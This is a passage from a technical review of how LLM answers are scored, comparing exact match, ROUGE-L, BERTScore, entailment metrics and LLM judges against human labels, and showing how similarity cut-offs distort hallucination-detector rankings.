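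An LLM judge did not separate the models either. GPT-4o graded answers using the question and the supporting text but not the reference, and its average correctness grades all fell between 4.94 and 5.00. One answer said the text did not give an oil well's location, although the reference named the town and state. The human raters gave that answer low marks, but GPT-4o gave it full marks. Doostmohammadi and colleagues had found GPT-4 similarly lenient when it graded without a reference.

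### ROUGE-L or likelihood-ranked accuracy

Sadrieh (2026) argues in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that researchers may prefer ROUGE-L to likelihood-ranked accuracy when studying prompt robustness, which is whether a model gives the same answer when the wording of the prompt changes. Likelihood-ranked accuracy measures how often the candidate answer to which the model assigns the highest likelihood is correct.

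Sadrieh first objects that this method supplies the candidate answers, which a model in normal use has to produce itself. The more important objection for these studies is that the method can hide the sensitivity to wording that they are meant to measure. The right answer only has to remain slightly more probable than the others, so a change of wording could alter the model's first word, the format of its answer or whether it follows the instruction, without changing its likelihood-ranked accuracy. The method also doesn't work for tasks without a fixed set of answers, such as summarization, and capable models soon approach the maximum score.

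Sadrieh's experiments support the last point. Sadrieh trained four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, by several methods meant to make them less sensitive to wording, and tested them on 11 datasets not used in training. Under ROUGE-L, the gap in scores between the best and worst wordings was 34% to 57% of a model's average score. Under likelihood-ranked accuracy, the gap was smaller for all four models, and most of the training methods became statistically indistinguishable for Qwen3-8B.

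These are good reasons to score the text a model writes, but exact match and parsed accuracy also score that text. Sadrieh examined six questions from a cause-and-effect dataset by hand and found that the models always wrote one of the two possible answers. Exact match would have worked on those questions without giving the models a list of candidate answers.

ROUGE-L can also understate a model's sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh's main measure of robustness is the variance of a question's score across wordings. If a model switches between the right label and a wrong one that scores 0.67, its ROUGE-L changes by a third as much as its exact-match score. Variance scales with the square of that change, so it is a ninth as large. A second model that switches just as often, but between labels with no words in common, would have nine times the variance of the first and so look less robust.

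## Can a similarity threshold tell right answers from wrong ones?

A metric can rank models correctly even if it misjudges some answers, but some research needs every answer judged correctly. The main example is research on hallucination detectors, which try to flag a language model's false answers without using a reference answer, often by measuring the model's uncertainty. Testing a detector requires answers already labelled true or false. Paying people to label thousands of answers is expensive, so many researchers instead score each answer's similarity to a reference and label it true if the score passes a cut-off.

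### From a score to a verdict

An output passes if its similarity to the reference reaches the cut-off, t, but researchers disagree about where to set it. In the earlier hallucination studies that Valjakka and colleagues review, the usual ROUGE-L cut-offs are 0.3 and 0.5. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) still uses cut-offs, counting an answer as right if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.7 or if its score from BLEURT-20, a similarity model trained on human ratings, is more than 0.5. Two 2025 papers also report different cut-offs for the same 2023 study by Kuhn and colleagues. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* gives 0.3, while *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, gives 0.5.

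A ROUGE-L cut-off also limits how long a right answer can be. Suppose an output of n words contains all m words of the reference in order. Its ROUGE-L is 2m / (m + n), so it passes only if

n ≤ m × (2 − t) / t

| Cut-off | Longest passing output, one-word reference | Longest passing output, three-word reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 words | 17 words |
| 0.5 | 3 words | 9 words |
| 0.7 | 1 word | 5 words |

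*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example of a right answer that scores low because it is longer than the reference. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so the twelve-word answer has a ROUGE-L of 2/13, or 0.15, and fails at all three cut-offs. In another example from the paper, the wrong answer "23 episodes" has a ROUGE-L of 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes at 0.3. No cut-off can accept the right answer and reject the wrong one, because the wrong one has the higher score.

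Whether an output passes the threshold can also depend on how its scores against multiple references are combined. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* averages ROUGE-L over all the references, whereas the software it compares its method with takes the highest score. If the references are "America" and "United States", the output "America" scores 1 against the first and 0 against the second. The highest score passes a threshold of 0.7, but the average, 0.5, does not, even though the output matches a reference word for word.

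### Labels from a fixed list

In a classification task, let M be the highest similarity score that any wrong label can get against a correct one. If the model always answers with a bare label from the label set, a cut-off above M accepts only the correct label. This gives the same results as exact match, so the similarity score adds nothing. A cut-off at or below M accepts at least one wrong label.

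For the entailment labels of the running example, M is 0.67 under ROUGE-L. The usual cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 are both lower, so a model that always chose a wrong label would get 100%. Under BERTScore, M would be at least 0.953 if the invented cosines used earlier were real, but finding its true value requires scoring every pair of labels with the chosen encoder. If the label set also contained "A entails B", M would be 1 under ROUGE-1, and no cut-off could separate right labels from wrong ones.

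A cut-off above M can differ from exact match only on outputs outside the label set, and it is unreliable on those outputs. With t = 0.8, ROUGE-L accepts "So B entails A", which exact match rejects. But it also accepts "B never entails A", which has the same score of 0.86.

A low cut-off is more useful when the labels share no words. "The sentiment is positive" has a ROUGE-L of 0.40 against "positive" and 0 against "negative", so t = 0.3 classifies both cases correctly. This is a crude way of extracting the label, and it fails on "positive, not negative", which scores 0.50 against either label.

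### Cut-offs against human labels

Questions with free-text answers have no label set, so a cut-off might be more useful for them. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 300 questions, drawn about equally from the datasets TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers.

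The target was a human judgment of factual correctness. An answer counted as wrong if it contradicted the reference or included any specific false detail. For example, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a wrong answer to a question about the capital of France, while "I am not sure" passes because it makes no false claim. By this standard, 38% to 51% of each model's answers were wrong. The two annotators agreed on 90.3% of the 300 answers that both labelled (κ = 0.81).

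For each model, the researchers tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They chose the best one on two thirds of the answers, used it to classify the remaining third as right or wrong, and rotated the thirds until every answer had been classified. This procedure, called cross-validation, avoids testing a cut-off on the same answers used to choose it.

| Metric | Answers from | Typical best cut-off | κ with human labels | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
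|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Llama-3-8B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 25 of 166 | 68 of 134 |
| ROUGE-L | Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.47 | 26 of 186 | 46 of 114 |
| ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.39 | 12 of 147 | 81 of 153 |
| BERTScore | Llama-3-8B | 0.85 | 0.32 | 50 of 166 | 51 of 134 |
| BERTScore | Gemma-2-9B | 0.85 | 0.49 | 56 of 186 | 21 of 114 |
| BERTScore | Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.39 | 40 of 147 | 51 of 153 |

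Every κ is far below the 0.81 between the two humans. Tuning the cut-off on the test answers themselves raised each κ by at most 0.07 and left the highest at 0.49, so a badly chosen cut-off is not the main reason for the low agreement. Two other metrics, METEOR and BARTScore, had cross-validated κ values between 0.26 and 0.45. Like GPTScore, BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given another.

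ROUGE-L's errors were mostly wrong answers that it accepted, including more than half of Mistral's wrong answers. The best cut-offs were only 0.03 to 0.07, far below the customary 0.3 or 0.5, because the answers were long. In a sample of 138 right answers, the median length was 51 words. A 51-word answer that contains a one-word reference has a ROUGE-L of 2/52, or 0.04. To reach 0.3, it would have to contain all the words of a nine-word reference. A cut-off low enough to accept the right answers also accepts many wrong ones that share a word or two with the reference.

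The best cut-off was lowest for Mistral because its answers were longer. When an output is much longer than the reference, doubling its length roughly halves its ROUGE-L score, even if the answer is equally correct. A cut-off that suits a terse model will therefore reject correct answers from a wordy one, while a cut-off low enough for the wordy model will accept more of the terse model's wrong answers.

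BERTScore values usually fall in a narrow, high band, and the best cut-off within that band differed by only 0.01 between models. Most of the errors for Gemma were right answers marked wrong, while the errors for Llama were split almost evenly between right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right.

Santilli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 450 answers, each labelled by four people. How well ROUGE-L and Sentence-BERT's cosine similarity agreed with the human labels depended heavily on the cut-off. The best cut-off changed with the task and the length of the answers. Some common cut-offs classified nearly every answer the same way, so they agreed with the human labels no better than chance.

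The recall-only variant of ROUGE-L does not penalize long answers. With a cut-off of 1, an answer passes if it contains every word of the reference in order, whatever else it contains. In Santilli and colleagues' test, this rule agreed with the human labels better than the other word-overlap and embedding scores, but less well than LLM judges and AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency. However, an answer can also pass by listing several possibilities.

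### What the judge is asked to check

Valjakka and colleagues also gave the 900 answers to seven LLM judges, using two main prompts. In the first, they told the judges to reject any claim that the reference did not support and to use no outside knowledge. In the second, they told the judges to reject only contradictions and specific false details, and explained that information missing from the reference does not count as a contradiction.

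The difference matters because the references are short. One model, when asked which city the River Yarra flows through, answered Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The reference, "Melbourne", does not support the added fact, so a judge following the first prompt should reject this correct answer.

The table gives each judge's κ with the human labels, for the answers of Llama, Gemma and Mistral in that order.

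| Judge | Support by the reference | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31, 0.24, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.77, 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53, 0.50, 0.19 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54, 0.59, 0.39 | 0.66, 0.69, 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57, 0.46, 0.38 | 0.59, 0.62, 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.48, 0.61, 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.47, 0.22 |

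With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 right answers, so it did worse than ROUGE-L. With the second prompt, it rejected only 40 of them. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed little between the prompts, and the study does not establish why. Llama-3-8B became too lenient with the second prompt and accepted 117 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers.

The second prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which could have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each instruction. Asking whether the answer was factually correct produced a κ of 0.71 with the short version and 0.74 with the structured one. Asking whether the reference supported the answer produced 0.41 and 0.31. The criterion therefore accounted for most of the difference in κ.

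A further experiment tested whether extra detail caused the false rejections. GPT-5.6 Sol took 138 answers that both humans had labelled as right and deleted everything but the core answer, which cut the average length from 48 words to 16. Under the first prompt, GPT-5-mini rejected 73 of the full answers but only 32 of the shortened ones.

Long answers were harder for nearly every method. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers. GPT-5-mini's κ under the factual-correctness prompt was 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on the cut-off ones. The κ for ROUGE-L fell from 0.45 to 0.25 and for BERTScore from 0.45 to 0.24, while agreement between the two humans fell only from 0.83 to 0.75.

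### Checking the ROUGE cut-off of 0.3

*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L, at the usual cut-off of 0.3, with human labels on 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches. It measured how well ROUGE-L detects wrong answers, so precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that ROUGE-L rejected.

| | Precision | Recall | κ with human labels |
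|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L at 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

(The paper's discussion at one point says ROUGE has high precision, but its table and abstract show the opposite.)

The published figures fit only one set of counts. The humans judged 70 answers wrong and 130 right. ROUGE and the judge each rejected 67 of the wrong answers, but ROUGE also rejected 100 of the right ones, while the judge rejected 24. The main error in Valjakka and colleagues' study was the opposite, accepting wrong answers, because its cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.07 were far more lenient than the 0.3 used here.

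The paper's main text describes a random sample with a balanced representation of conflicts between ROUGE and the judge, while its appendix describes a deliberate selection of conflicts. The error counts show that the sample contained both conflicts and agreements. In each conflict, either ROUGE or the judge, but not both, must differ from the humans. ROUGE made 103 errors and the judge made 27, so there were between 76 and 130 conflicts.

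The humans also found 65% of the sample right, whereas the judge accepted only 36% to 39% of Mistral's answers on the full dataset. When more answers are right, ROUGE can wrongly reject more of them, which lowers the precision of its rejections. Measured against the judge's verdicts across three full datasets, that precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B. BERTScore did worse on the same comparison.

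The cut-off also distorted estimates of the models' accuracy. On the Google questions, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% under ROUGE with a cut-off of 0.3 and 39.0% under the judge. When the prompt included five worked examples with short answers, the ROUGE-based accuracy rose to 20.9%, while the judge's figure fell slightly, to 35.8%. The examples made Mistral's answers look more like the references without making them more accurate.

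### Detector rankings

Researchers usually score a hallucination detector by AUROC, the probability that it assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The score depends on how the answers are labeled right or wrong.

Random errors in those labels do limited harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive what happens if each label flips with probability p:

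measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

This is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. With p = 0.1, two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would get measured values of 0.74 and 0.66. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher.

A ROUGE-L threshold makes systematic errors because it tends to reject long answers. Many detectors also assign more uncertainty to long answers, for instance because they use the probability of the whole text, which is a product of token probabilities and shrinks with every token. When ROUGE-L wrongly rejects a long answer and such a detector flags it too, the evaluation counts the flag as correct.

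*The Illusion of Progress* shows the effect clearly by testing detectors with both sets of labels. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral's answers to the Google questions, without worked examples. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning, and perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. eRank and EigenScore use the model's internal activations.

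| Detector | Labels from ROUGE-L at 0.3 | Labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

With the ROUGE labels, counting words beats every real detector. Semantic entropy ranks fifth with those labels but first with the judge's. The paper reports that perplexity's score falls by 45.9%, but this is the difference divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, 0.852, the fall is 31%.

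In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences of each answer, which added length but no information. After four repetitions, the AUROC based on ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Santilli and colleagues likewise found that answer length alone was competitive with real detectors when the labels came from similarity scores, but ranked last when they came from LLM judges.

A researcher could make a particular detector look better by choosing the scoring rule that favors it. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a detector based on the least probable token in an answer ranked in the top three in 12.5% of tests when the labels came from an average over several LLM judges. When they picked the most favorable scoring rule for that detector, the share rose to 50%.

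### Entailment instead of similarity

Yotkova and colleagues replaced similarity with entailment, the relation between sentences in the running example. They designed a metric, Context-Aware Precision (CAP), to give higher scores to answers in the better of their eight classes of correctness. The table lists the classes from best to worst, with the top three counting as equally good. The last column gives each class's average CAP score, based on 1,638 answers labelled by humans.

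| Class | Meaning | Average CAP |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the reference | 0.99 |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | 0.87 |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also right | 0.32 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Right, with true extra information | 0.50 |
| Partial | Only part of the required information | 0.78 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Right, with false extra information | 0.38 |
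| Invalid | Wrong | 0.15 |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question's premise | 0.04 |

CAP first uses a small language model to turn the question and the reference into a statement, and does the same with the question and the output. A second model, trained on natural language inference, then estimates the probability that one statement entails the other, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. The score in one direction is

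D = P(entailment) + 0.30 × P(neutral)

and the final score combines both directions:

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → output) + 0.15 × D(output → reference)

Suppose the question is which gases air contains and the reference is "nitrogen and oxygen". If the inference model is certain of every relation, an answer that contradicts the reference in both directions scores 0. The partial answer "nitrogen" follows from the reference, but the reference does not follow from it, so it scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.895. The answer "nitrogen, oxygen and argon" is right and more informative, but it scores 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405 because the reference does not mention argon.

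On 7,827 test answers, CAP gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.7% of the time, against 51.6% to 56.2% for BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and 61.1% for COMET, a translation metric trained on human ratings. Its advantage was largest when a right answer came with a false statement. CAP ranked right answers with true additions above those with false additions in 69.5% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for BERTScore and 27.7% for ROUGE-L. But it ranked right answers with true additions above partial answers only 16.3% of the time, as the air example would suggest.

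Valjakka and colleagues had found a more extreme case of this weakness. When they used an inference model to check only whether the reference entailed the answer, a cut-off of 0.5 rejected 468 of the 499 right answers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the test answers, following a separate instruction for each class, such as keeping the reference answer and adding one false detail. Human labels for the 1,638 checked answers agreed well with the intended classes (κ = 0.78), but models in ordinary use make these errors in different proportions and perhaps in less obvious ways. Yotkova and colleagues also tuned CAP's two weights on other answers from the same benchmark, which may have given it some advantage over the untuned metrics.

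They then tested CAP on real answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B, which humans sorted into the same classes. The averages mostly followed the intended order, but 2 to 6 of the 25 pairs of classes were reversed, depending on the model.

Yotkova and colleagues suggest that CAP cut-offs could classify answers automatically. The averages make this look difficult for valid alternatives, which neither entail the reference nor follow from it. GPT-4o's 235 valid alternatives had an average CAP of 0.32, and its 123 invalid answers averaged 0.26. Gemini's valid alternatives averaged lower than its invalid answers (0.27 versus 0.39), so a cut-off low enough to accept most of its valid alternatives would probably accept most of its invalid answers too.

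## When is exact match the score that is wrong?

Much of the evidence so far has used exact match as the standard for judging similarity scores, but exact match also makes errors when compared with human judgments of correctness. It produces false negatives (right answers that score 0) and false positives (wrong answers that score 1). For example, the valid alternatives that CAP barely separated from wrong answers also tend to score 0 on exact match, although human annotators judged them right.

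False negatives are much more common than false positives. On questions with free-text answers, they can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points and rank models in the wrong order. On tasks with a closed label set, most of them come from output formatting, and extracting the label removes them.

### Right answers that score 0

Exact match rejects many right answers because they use another name for the same thing. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) includes a question about which of two sports leagues makes more money. The reference answer is "National Football League" and the model's answer is "the NFL", so the two share no words. The paper's other examples include "scapula" for "shoulder blade".

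Differences in units and date formats cause similar mismatches. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) cites a question about rising sea levels with the reference answer "50–140 cm". The answer "0.5–1.4 m" gives the same range but scores 0. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), the reference is "8 September 2010" and the model wrote "September 8, 2010".

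Chatbots also tend to explain their answers or put them in a sentence. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", which exact match rejects if the reference is "1995". Extra information can even improve on the reference. Asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, one system in Bulian and colleagues' data named both HIV/AIDS and immunosuppressive medication, while the reference had only HIV/AIDS. Bulian and colleagues therefore define equivalence in one direction, so that an answer is equivalent to the reference if it keeps all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or superfluous.

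The list of accepted answers may also be incomplete. Kamalloo and colleagues mention a question about the former name of Beijing whose list included "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also right. Some questions have too many right answers to list, such as one that asks for an example of a government monopoly.

Similarity metrics do not reliably give high scores to correct answers that exact match rejects. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus compared several metrics with human labels on 3,030 reference-answer pairs with no words in common. The Spearman correlation with the human labels was 0.17 for BERTScore with a standard encoder and at most 0.26 for any metric, including one they had trained on names. Another metric, a neural network that processes both answers together, gave "11" and "eleven" a similarity of 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other.

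### How far exact match understates accuracy

Before large language models, the gap between exact match and human judgment was moderate. Bulian and colleagues studied systems that copy a short answer out of a passage from the SQuAD dataset. Human raters judged 17,655 cases in which the system's answer did not match the reference, and considered the two equivalent in 55% of them.

| | Exact match | Human judgment |
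|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| XLNet | 88.6% | 96.7% |
| Luke | 89.8% | 96.8% |

Exact match understated all three systems but kept them in the right order.

Kamalloo and colleagues found a far larger gap for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat-style model. They gave 301 questions from Google searches to 12 systems, ten of which looked up passages in Wikipedia before answering. Two people judged whether each answer was correct, using a search engine when needed, and a third settled their disagreements.

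| | Exact match | Human correctness |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| EMDR², the best system on exact match | 53.2% | 73.1% |
| DPR, the worst of the ten lookup systems | 45.9% | 58.8% |

The two versions of InstructGPT came last on exact match, but human judges rated one of them first and the other joint fourth. Kendall's τ between the exact-match and human rankings was 0.23. By the published scores, exact match put 24 of the 66 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the judges, and 17 of those pairs involved InstructGPT. Among the ten lookup systems, it ordered 36 of 45 pairs as the judges did. Exact match therefore ranked systems fairly well when they answered in a similar style, but badly when some wrote more freely.

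Of the 493 right answers that exact match had rejected, about half had the same meaning as a reference answer. Another 21% answered questions that call for a list or have many possible answers, and 15% were more or less precise than the reference, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960". Another 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

A looser matching rule helps, but scores can still fall well below those from human evaluation. Wang and colleagues counted a language model's answer as right if it contained any of the reference answers. They kept strict exact match for one older system, which gave short answers. On 3,020 Google questions, all five systems still scored 10 to 17 percentage points lower than in human evaluation. GPT-4 scored 61.8% under the looser rule and 78.8% in human evaluation.

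Wang and colleagues conclude that the rankings also diverge significantly, but the scores in their main comparison don't bear this out. Matching and human evaluation disagreed on one of the ten pairs of systems on the Google questions and on none in a second dataset, TriviaQA. (A later table gives different human scores, which would reverse three pairs, but the earlier ones fit the paper's precision and recall figures.)

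Later studies also find large gaps. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on four reading-comprehension datasets. On one of these, Quoref, Mixtral 8x7B scored 13.9% on exact match and Qwen 2 7B scored 33.7%. An LLM judge ranked them the other way round, giving Mixtral 81.2% and Qwen 61.1%.

Ho and colleagues also compared the scores with human labels on 1,288 answers. The average correlation was 0.85 for the judge and 0.22 for exact match, but the second figure is probably too low. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in this sample matched the reference exactly, for reasons such as writing "93.5%" instead of "93.5". In the study's larger samples, of about 1,000 questions per dataset, the same model matched exactly on 61% of Quoref questions and 34% of DROP questions. The human-labelled sample must therefore have contained unusually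 many exact-match failures.

Generated code has the same problem. In *Less Is More* (2026), Qwen 72B wrote queries for searching the structure of computer programs. 26.7% were identical to the reference query, but 43.3% returned the same result. The result was the target here, although different queries can occasionally return the same result by coincidence. The gap was smaller when the model filled in a structured form and a fixed program turned the form into a query, because each form could produce only one query.

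*Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) counts an answer as right if the reference appears in the answer's first 50 tokens. This rule generally gave lower accuracy than an LLM judge but led to the same conclusions about which methods were better. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, too, a rule that allowed extra text understated accuracy but did not change the ranking much.

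### Wrong answers that score 1

False positives are rare even under a loose matching rule. Across Wang and colleagues' answers to the Google questions, the rule accepted about 59%, and only 2% of those were wrong. It rejected the rest, and 35% of those were right. A wrong answer can pass this rule if it mentions the reference only to deny it, but that answer would fail strict exact match.

These figures leave out false positives caused by errors in the references. Wang and colleagues kept references with factual errors and judged answers against them, so a model that repeated such an error counted as right. In an example from Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, the reference for a question about what to call a person who cannot speak is wrongly given as "sign language", so exact match rejects "mute" and would accept "sign language".

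Wrong references usually cause more false negatives than false positives. Suppose 5% of the references in a two-label task are wrong, and a model is right 95% of the time, independently of those errors. Of all outputs, exact match then rejects 4.75% that are right and accepts 0.25% that are wrong. The second figure grows if the model tends to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the references.

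A model can also reach the right label by guessing. If it knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among k labels on the rest, its expected accuracy a is

a = s + (1 − s) / k

On the entailment task, with k = 3, an accuracy of 80% implies that the model can solve s = 70% of the questions and gets another 10% right by lucky guesses. Exact match should accept those guesses because their labels are correct, but the 80% overstates the share of questions the model can solve. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the model has to write a name or a date.

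The parser can even produce an answer label that the model never gave. *ABCD* (2026) describes the usual scoring of MMLU-Pro, a test whose options are lettered A to J. If the first extraction rules fail, the software takes the last standalone letter from A to J. An output that ends "as far as I can tell" would then count as option I and be marked right whenever option I was correct.

### Is a gap benign?

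A low exact-match score alongside a high similarity score sometimes reflects only harmless differences in wording. Yotkova and colleagues tested the small model that writes CAP's statements on 1,100 held-out items. It scored 96.6 on BLEU and 98.1 on ROUGE-L, but only 76.7% of its statements matched the reference statements exactly. The researchers inspected outputs by hand and report that most of the statements that didn't match exactly kept the intended meaning.

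The scores alone could not have established this. If every exact match had a ROUGE-L of 1, the other statements must have averaged

(0.981 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767) = 0.92

A twelve-word statement with one changed word gets the same score. The changed word could be a harmless article or the answer itself.

A further manual check of 1,353 generated statements suggests how many of the differences mattered. Annotators found that 90.0% were correct, 1.2% had only grammatical errors, 1.3% distorted the meaning, and 7.5% failed as statements, mostly because they just joined the question to the answer. This sample is larger than the held-out set, so it must include other outputs. But if the same rates applied to the held-out set, about 97 of its 1,100 statements would be distorted or failed. Since about 256 did not match exactly, 38% of the non-matches would be faulty and the rest benign. Only 14 statements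 would distort the meaning.

The faults were also concentrated in one type of question. When the question came after introductory sentences, 32.9% of the statements failed and another 9.6% distorted the meaning. For sentence-completion and fill-in-the-blank questions, both figures were zero.

To tell a benign gap from one that hides errors, an evaluator has to read a random sample of the non-matching outputs for each type of question, mainly checking whether the difference affects a name, a number, a unit, a negation or the order of two terms. The sample has to be large enough, because even if n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With fifty error-free outputs, the rate could still be 6%, or about 15 of the 256 non-matches. The evaluator should also read some of the exact matches, since false positives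 caused by wrong references occur only there.

### Format failures and classification failures

In a classification task, an output can fail exact match because the model chose the wrong label or because it gave the right label in the wrong format. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions like the one in the running example, and the parser finds every label but can't interpret "A follows from B".

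| Output | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right label alone ("B entails A") | 70 | 40 |
| Right label in a sentence ("The answer is B entails A") | 5 | 45 |
| Right meaning in other words ("A follows from B") | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong label alone | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong label in a sentence | 1 | 8 |
| Exact-match accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| Parsed accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Human correctness | 75% | 88% |

P leads by 30 points on exact match, but Q leads by 10 on parsed accuracy. Of the 60 outputs by Q that fail exact match, only 12 give the wrong classification. The other 48 give the right one in the wrong format. Format errors matter if another program has to read the label, since Q returns something other than a bare label 56 times in 100. But they aren't evidence that Q misunderstands how the sentences relate.

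Differences of this size occur in practice. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on 15 tasks, with instructions to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. Software extracted that answer and compared it with the reference, using exact match for multiple-choice questions and ROUGE-L for questions about a passage. The resulting scores were measured against the verdicts of an LLM judge, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of a random sample. The table shows the differences between these scores and the judge's, in percentage points.

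| | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 | −28.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −18.4 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −20.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −25.1 |

On multiple choice, exact match was almost perfectly accurate for Gemma but lowered Qwen-3 32B by about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. The software found a final answer in nearly all of Qwen's outputs. Of the 23.8 points Qwen lost, 23.3 were lost when the software compared that answer with the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues say such losses often occur because a model follows the required format but writes too much. For example, an answer that gives both the option's letter and its text would not match a reference that has only the letter. Larger models don't necessarily lose fewer points, since Qwen-3 32B lost far more than Qwen-3 4B.

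Extraction can also fail more often for some models than for others. In *ABCD*, the main extraction rule worked on more than 95% of outputs from most models but on only about 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.

### Why a closed label set is different

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give detailed results for 13 models. On questions about a passage, all 13 lost at least 12 points under exact match, including those that almost always followed the format. Better extraction would not have recovered most of those points, because a free-form answer can be correct without matching any of the references. The objection to exact match is therefore strong for free-form answers.

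When a task has a closed set of labels, the instructions define which strings count as answers. Once the model has chosen a label and the software has extracted it correctly, synonyms, units and levels of detail no longer matter. Ho and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their study because exact match causes few problems there. The gap for Qwen-3 32B is a reason to fix the comparison, not to give partial credit for a wrong option.

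Exact match can still be unfair on a closed label set if two labels are defensible. A review that praises the food and criticises the service might reasonably be "neutral" or "mixed", but exact match counts only the annotator's choice as correct. A similarity score would not solve this, because it compares the two words without considering the review. The evaluator would have to accept both labels for that item or define them more clearly.

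## How should a categorical LLM output be scored?

Before running any model, the evaluator should write down the full label set, what each label means, and what to do with an item that fits two of them. The prompt should then include this list and specify a format for the answer, such as a last line containing only the label. Without the list, a model might write "high priority" where the reference has "urgent", and the evaluator would have to guess whether the two mean the same thing.

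The answer format can affect how many outputs are usable, so it is worth testing on practice items. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) had two models check claims against evidence and answer with either labels or codes. It flagged a test case if any response in it was unusable. On the SciFact dataset, it flagged 14.9% of Llama's cases with labels and 2.4% with codes, but on FEVEROUS it flagged 8.2% with labels and 14.0% with codes. For Qwen, the share flagged never exceeded 0.2%.

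### A rule that ignores the reference

The evaluator should also write a rule for extracting the label before seeing any results. If they read one model's failures and then add patterns to handle them, that model's score will rise while the others stay the same. If the rule is faulty, the evaluator can correct it, but then has to rerun it on every model's outputs and report the change.

The rule for extracting a label from an output should not use the reference. A rule that searches each output for the correct label would accept "urgent or routine" on every item. The parser in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* does not use the reference, and it treats responses with conflicting labels, negations or expressions of uncertainty as unusable. Small parsing details also matter. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a test of how well models simulate people's survey answers, matches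 whole numbers so that "10" is not parsed as option 1.

### Unusable outputs

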